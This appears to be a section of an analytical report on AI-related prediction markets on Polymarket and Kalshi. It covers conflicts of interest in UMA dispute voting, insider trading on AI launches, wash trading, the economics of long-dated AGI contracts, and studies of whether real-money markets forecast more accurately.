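Critics of UMA's votes object mainly to who casts them. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found at least one voter with money on the result in about one in five disputes. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Over a year, the disputes covered nearly 2,000 contracts and about $5 billion, according to Market Briefs. UMA ruled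 on 230 contracts in April 2026 alone, up from 79 six months earlier.

Barron's (2026) found conflicts of interest far more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months, at least one voter had an active bet in 36 (72%). Even with a sample this small, luck couldn't explain the difference from the Journal's one in five. The two newspapers looked at different periods and may have linked wallets to voters differently.

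In all 36 cases, the voters' choices matched their bets. Traders with money at stake therefore help decide whether they get paid, which a court would not allow. We can't tell from this whether the voters were honest or corrupt, because someone who honestly believes the answer is No would also bet on No and vote for No.

Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to the brokerage Webull. Other figures are higher because they include challenges that never reach a vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* counted 558 disputes among 140,582 events up to October 2025, or about 0.4%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%.

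These percentages are small partly because most contracts have an obvious result. The share is presumably higher among contracts that depend on a phrase such as "announces that it has created". Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of disputed events at $972 million, though this doesn't measure losses from wrong rulings. A single market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit drew more than $200 million. After UMA's voters settled it at No, traders accused them of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

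Polymarket also told Barron's that voters have a strong reason to be honest, because they lose tokens for incorrect votes. This penalty works less well against ten wallets with most of the votes than against a lone voter with a bad motive, because the majority determines which votes are incorrect. A voter who goes by "Scout" told the Journal that he routinely bets on disputes he helps decide, and defended the practice.

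In theory, someone could also take over the vote by buying a majority of UMA's tokens. Shepstone estimates that 51% would cost about $22 million, while Polymarket holds about $330 million of customers' money. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because an attacker could collect only on disputed markets where they held a position, and buying that many tokens would push up the price. But UMA's designers meant an attack to cost more than it could earn, and at these figures that is no longer certain.

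The best evidence in UMA's favour is an experiment by Wen and colleagues. They gave language models with web access the rules of 259 disputed markets and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, so a reader with no bet usually reaches the same answer as UMA's voters. The other 27 rulings weren't necessarily wrong, but the experiment doesn't rule out that bets swayed some of them.

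### Trading on inside information about AI launches

Employees of AI companies often know a release date before the public does, and some appear to have bet on it. Early in 2026, OpenAI told staff it had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

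The same report includes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which found that 13 new wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. Unusual Whales flagged as suspicious 77 positions taken in 60 wallets since March 2023, on subjects including the release of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In one case, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a new wallet was used to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again.

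This evidence does not prove who owned the wallets. One person can open many wallets, and anyone who searches years of trades for successful newcomers will find some who won by luck. Luck is a harder explanation to accept for the 13 wallets because they all appeared so close to the launch. No public evidence connects them to the employee OpenAI dismissed.

In a later, smaller case, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to The Information.

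Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook bars anyone with material non-public information about a contract's subject, anyone with influence over the outcome, and all employees of the contract's source from trading that contract. A release contract names the AI company as its source, so OpenAI employees may not bet on an OpenAI release, even if they know nothing about it. The contract on whether any company will announce AGI also names news outlets as sources, including Axios and Reuters, so their employees may not trade it either.

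In February 2026, Kalshi penalized two people for insider trading, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. One was a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, and the other was a former candidate for governor of California. In one of the cases, Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) cites the same ban under a new rule number. Neither case involved AI. The further measures Kalshi announced in March targeted political and sports markets, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Prediction market Kalshi reveals new insider trading rules* (2026).

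Kalshi has since begun asking traders who employs them before they can enter markets with a high risk of insider trading. It has opened more than 150 investigations in 2026, blocked more than 100 suspected trades and referred more than 20 cases to law enforcement, according to LeoDex's *Kalshi Requires Employment Disclosure to Combat Insider Trading Risk*. The employer check should catch an OpenAI engineer who answers truthfully, but it won't catch a friend the engineer tips off, even though the ban covers the friend too.

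Polymarket was more welcoming at first. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios it was "cool" that the exchange gives people a financial incentive to "divulge information to the market". Its AI markets trade mainly on its international exchange, where people use pseudonymous wallets on a public ledger. Outsiders such as Unusual Whales can therefore spot a suspicious bet but usually can't identify the person behind it. In the one confirmed OpenAI case, the only known penalty came from the employer.

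## Does real money make the AI prices more accurate?

Defenders of real-money markets argue that the money gives traders a reason to be accurate. People who forecast carelessly lose money, so they either improve or have less to bet next time. People who know more than the market can profit, which gives them a reason to take part and do research. Anyone who notices a wrong price can make money by trading until it is right. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) cites the economist Robin Hanson for the usual slogan, that traders must "put their money where their mouth is".

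The best recent evidence for this argument is Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), which uses anonymized 2024 election trading records from Kalshi. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns, while people who traded only once earned the lowest. On this view, prices can be accurate even if most traders are foolish, as long as a small group of professionals bets enough to correct their errors.

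Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) similarly argues that the largest trader in that election, who made almost $50 million on Donald Trump's victory, pushed the price toward the truth. But a single election can't show whether the trader was well informed or lucky.

Professionals will only correct a price if it is worth their time. In AI markets, it often isn't.

### How much money is in the AI markets?

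The monthly figures below come from DeFi Rate. The figures for the contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI come from Struct and from Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*

| Market | Recorded volume |
|---|---|
| Polymarket, best AI company, December 2025 | $36.3 million |
| Polymarket, best AI company, October 2026 | $4.2 million |
| Kalshi, top AI model, October 2026 | $97,000 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI in 2024 | $907,000 |
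| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | $358,000 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (up to June 2026) | $78,000 |

The gap between the exchanges was even wider in June 2026 than in October. Polymarket's monthly market drew $22 million that June, and Kalshi's drew $56,000.

The AGI contracts are tiny by comparison. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed 504 traders and $9,139 in liquidity for the current contract. Many of the trades are for a few dollars, and in one, somebody bought 15 contracts at 11 cents for $1.67. Losing so little is unlikely to make anyone forecast more carefully. An expert who was certain that OpenAI would make no such announcement could have bought "No" at 89 cents, but spending $9,139 at that price would earn only about $1,100, and less once the purchases moved the price.

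Markets on model releases can be much bigger. Bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million when Drew wrote about them in *When Will We Reach AGI* for The Information. That is enough money to attract people who follow the company closely or work there.

### Why volume overstates what a market knows

Volume counts the contracts that have already changed hands, so it can be high even when the order book is almost empty.

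Some of the volume is also in contracts with no chance of winning. Polymarket's leaderboard market for the end of 2025 included a contract on "Company B", a placeholder that Polymarket could rename to add a company. Struct recorded $447,000 of volume and 531 traders in it. In one trade, someone bought 16,000 of these contracts at a tenth of a cent each, for $16 in total. If a data site counts every contract at its $1 face value, that trade adds $16,000 to the volume. DeFi Rate counts Kalshi's volume this way, so Kalshi's traders paid less than $97,000 in October.

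Other volume comes from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or accomplices and nobody takes a real position. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched for it in every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. They scored each wallet on how readily it closed its positions, then repeatedly blended that score with the scores of the wallets it traded with. Wallets that open and close positions mainly with one another end up with high scores. In one chain of trades, 95 contracts on a US jobs report passed from wallet to wallet for about a day, often within 15 seconds of the previous trade.

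By this measure, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume looked like wash trading. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. The share also varied by subject, from 45% in sports to 3% in cryptocurrency. Sirolly and colleagues give no figure for AI. They stress that these are estimates, and results differ by method. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, put the share in the 2024 presidential market at about a third. Sirolly and colleagues' main method flagged nothing in the largest presidential contracts.

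Two conditions that encouraged wash trading also applied to the $36 million leaderboard market of December 2025. Polymarket charged no fee on it and had confirmed two months earlier that it would give away a new cryptocurrency token. Traders often inflate their volume before such a giveaway, hoping for a bigger share. Some of the $36 million may therefore be wash trading, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

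### Why a wrong AGI price can last

Even a trader who is right about AGI may have to wait years to be paid. In April 2026, Kalshi's contracts put the chance of an announcement by OpenAI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare. Suppose a trader thinks the true chance for 2030 is only 35%. The yearly return on buying No and holding it to the end is:

return = ((1 − q) / (n + f))^(1/T) − 1

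Here q is the trader's own probability of an announcement, n the price of No, f the fee and T the number of years. A No contract costs 56 cents plus a fee of 1.7 cents, and on average it pays 65 cents. That is a gain of 12.6% over 3.7 years, or only 3.2% a year, which a safe bond might match. If the exchange also pays 3% interest on the stake, the total return is a little over 6% a year.

The wait also puts off people who think the price is too low. If the market pays no interest, a trader who thinks Yes has a 35% chance and wants to earn 5% a year has no reason to buy Yes or No while Yes trades between about 28 and 47 cents. The price can therefore be 10 points wrong without offering that trader a worthwhile profit. Traders can sell early if the price moves their way, but in a thin market they may not find a buyer. Page and Clemen (2013) modelled the effect of waiting and found that it makes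 long-running markets overprice unlikely outcomes.

The wait matters much less for the contract that ends in December 2026. Someone who estimated a 5% chance of Yes in June and bought No at 89 cents could expect to earn about 6% after fees in half a year. That is a good return, so if the price was wrong, the more likely reason is that so little money was on offer.

Another objection is that a Yes contract on AGI pays out only when money may have lost much of its value, either because AI has made everything cheap or because things have gone very badly. If a trader thinks the chance of AGI is 30% but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterwards, they should pay no more than about 18 cents for Yes, so the price would understate the probability.

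The reply is that these contracts pay on an announcement, and a dollar would buy as much the day after OpenAI's press release as it did the day before. AGI could also make money matter more, for example to someone who expects to lose their job to it. In that case, people would buy Yes as insurance, which would push the price too high. The objection is stronger for a contract that pays only after AI has transformed the economy.

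### Do the two exchanges agree on AGI?

Kalshi and Polymarket have nearly identical contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, so their prices should be close. Yes traded at 10.6 to 12 cents on Polymarket around the middle of 2026, according to Struct, compared with 15% on Kalshi in April. Most of that difference may be due to the different dates. If an announcement is equally likely in every month, a 15% chance in mid-April falls to about 12% by mid-June because less time is left. These prices are therefore not evidence that the two exchanges disagreed.

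A real gap could easily persist, though. Suppose Yes costs 5 cents on Kalshi and 13 cents on Polymarket. A trader could buy Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for about 93 cents, including fees, and collect $1 if both exchanges settle the same way. But only Polymarket counts press reports as evidence. If the press reported that OpenAI had announced AGI but OpenAI denied it, Kalshi could settle at No and Polymarket at Yes, and the trader would lose both bets. The trade is also closed to US residents, and the Polymarket contract holds so little money that the trade would earn only a few hundred dollars.

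Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that price gaps between exchanges are normal. They compared more than 100,000 events across ten exchanges and found that about 6% had a counterpart elsewhere. Even in the busiest of these markets, prices typically differed by 2 to 4% after trading costs. They attribute the gaps to differences in rules and to traders having to leave money on both exchanges until the result if they bet on both. Before the 2024 presidential election, Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices on Trump were about 3 cents apart, and at times 7. In the 2012 race, Rothschild and Pennock found the same contract on Mitt Romney priced at 19.6 cents on one exchange and 29.8 cents on another.

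Within a single exchange, traders are much better at removing inconsistencies. If Yes on every possible winner of Polymarket's leaderboard market costs 97 cents in total, a trader can buy them all and be certain to collect $1. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made $40 million on Polymarket from this and related strategies. But such trades only make the prices add up. If Google is priced at 80% and Anthropic at 20% when the true chances are 60% and 40%, the total is still 100%, so there is no riskless profit to take.

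### Have real-money markets been more accurate?

The most direct test compared a real-money market with one that used play money. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded prices for 208 American football games in 2003 on TradeSports, where people bet dollars, and on NewsFutures, where they bet points and a few of the players with the most points could win small prizes. The average error, measured as the probability given to the losing team, was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures, a negligible difference.

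Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to the rich, whether or not they forecast well. In a play-money market, people become rich only by forecasting well. The researchers chose football partly because the relevant information is public, so their experiment couldn't show how well real money draws out information that few people have. Later research found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events other than sports.

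Servan-Schreiber (2026) still argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that money is unnecessary. The article cites four political upsets in 2016 and 2017, on which Hypermind, a play-money market, was 17% more accurate than the betting exchange Betfair and 16% more accurate than the real-money market PredictIt. Four events are too few to settle the matter, and Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind.

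The 2024 US elections provided far more data, but the two main studies rank the exchanges differently. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* analysed more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the campaign. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, predicted 93% of its markets correctly, according to PredictStreet's *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026). Polymarket, which had the deepest trading, was the least accurate, according to the summary of the results in Nechepurenko's *Price as Focal Point* (2026).

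Crane and Strumpf found PredictIt less accurate than its rivals. In the national presidential race, its Brier score was 0.219, while four markets without PredictIt's cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better). The poll-based models did worse still, at 0.241 to 0.252. But this is one race scored day after day, so any forecaster who leaned toward Trump looks good. Clinton and Huang's result covers many more questions, but the exchanges didn't all list the same ones, and some exchanges may have had easier questions than others.

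Crane and Strumpf's results for the House of Representatives are more relevant to AI because Kalshi's AI contracts are closer in size to the House contracts than to the presidential one. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House races six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Its three AI contracts in October 2026 averaged about $32,000 at face value. On the House races, Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%, while FiveThirtyEight's free statistical model scored 0.192. Low volume may not be the only reason for Kalshi's poor score, since the House contracts were also new.

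The largest study of calibration shows that a price can mean different things in different subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit this equation:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. A higher b means that prices are too close to 50%. For Kalshi's political markets a week before the result, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. For weather markets in the final hour, b was 0.69, which means that prices were too far from 50%. Across all subjects, b averaged 1.32 for trades more than a month before the result, which fits the argument that long waits leave errors uncorrected.

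None of these studies gives a result for AI. The football and election studies contain no AI questions, and Le puts Polymarket's technology launches in a catch-all group that the study doesn't score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, uses AI questions from a prediction market but scores them together with politics and economics questions in one set of 322. Nobody seems to have scored the same AI questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus, which would be the obvious way to test whether real money improves accuracy.

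### A simple forecast to beat

Without such a study, the monthly leaderboard markets allow a rough check. From August 2025 to October 2026, the forecast "last month's Polymarket winner wins again" was right in 12 of 14 months, failing only in February and October 2026. A market has to beat this forecast to show any skill.

Someone who gave last month's winner a 6-in-7 chance every month would have had a Brier score of 0.122, though choosing exactly 6 in 7 takes hindsight. A market that always priced the last winner at 95% would have scored slightly worse, at 0.131. If that price had dropped to 50% only at the start of February and October, the score would have been 0.038. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the prices at the start of two months, which are too few to tell skill from luck.

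Prices late in the month are an even weaker test of accuracy. Google was priced at 97.25% on Polymarket on 24 November 2026, but it had won in October and was already leading the leaderboard with six days left.

Kalshi's contracts on named models are harder to predict. Betting on the previous month's winning model would have paid off in only 7 of the 14 months, and two of the other months had no previous winner to bet on. Kalshi's traders therefore have more opportunity to show skill, but they can win far less money by doing so.

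### Do insiders improve the prices?

Insiders are the clearest example of real money adding knowledge that play money would not. The new wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser just before its launch pushed the price toward the right answer, and few people would risk their job at OpenAI to win points. If only accuracy matters, this favours real money.

But insiders take their profits from other traders, who protect themselves by quoting worse prices. Sirolly and colleagues cite a standard model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a release this month is 50% likely, and one order in ten comes from an employee who knows the answer. The other nine are as likely to be for Yes as for No. Someone who sells Yes at 50 cents loses money on average, because the employee buys only when the release is coming. To break even, the seller has to charge 55 cents. For the same reason,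 a buyer can offer only 45. The employee's trading therefore creates a 10-cent spread, which everyone else has to pay.

A wide spread discourages people who have done careful research but have no inside information from trading. Someone who has worked out that the true chance is 54% can't profit by buying at 55 cents, so their research isn't reflected in the price. Insiders probably make release markets more accurate in the last day or two, when they know the date and the public doesn't. In the weeks before, when a forecast would be more useful, the fear of trading against them may well make the price less accurate.
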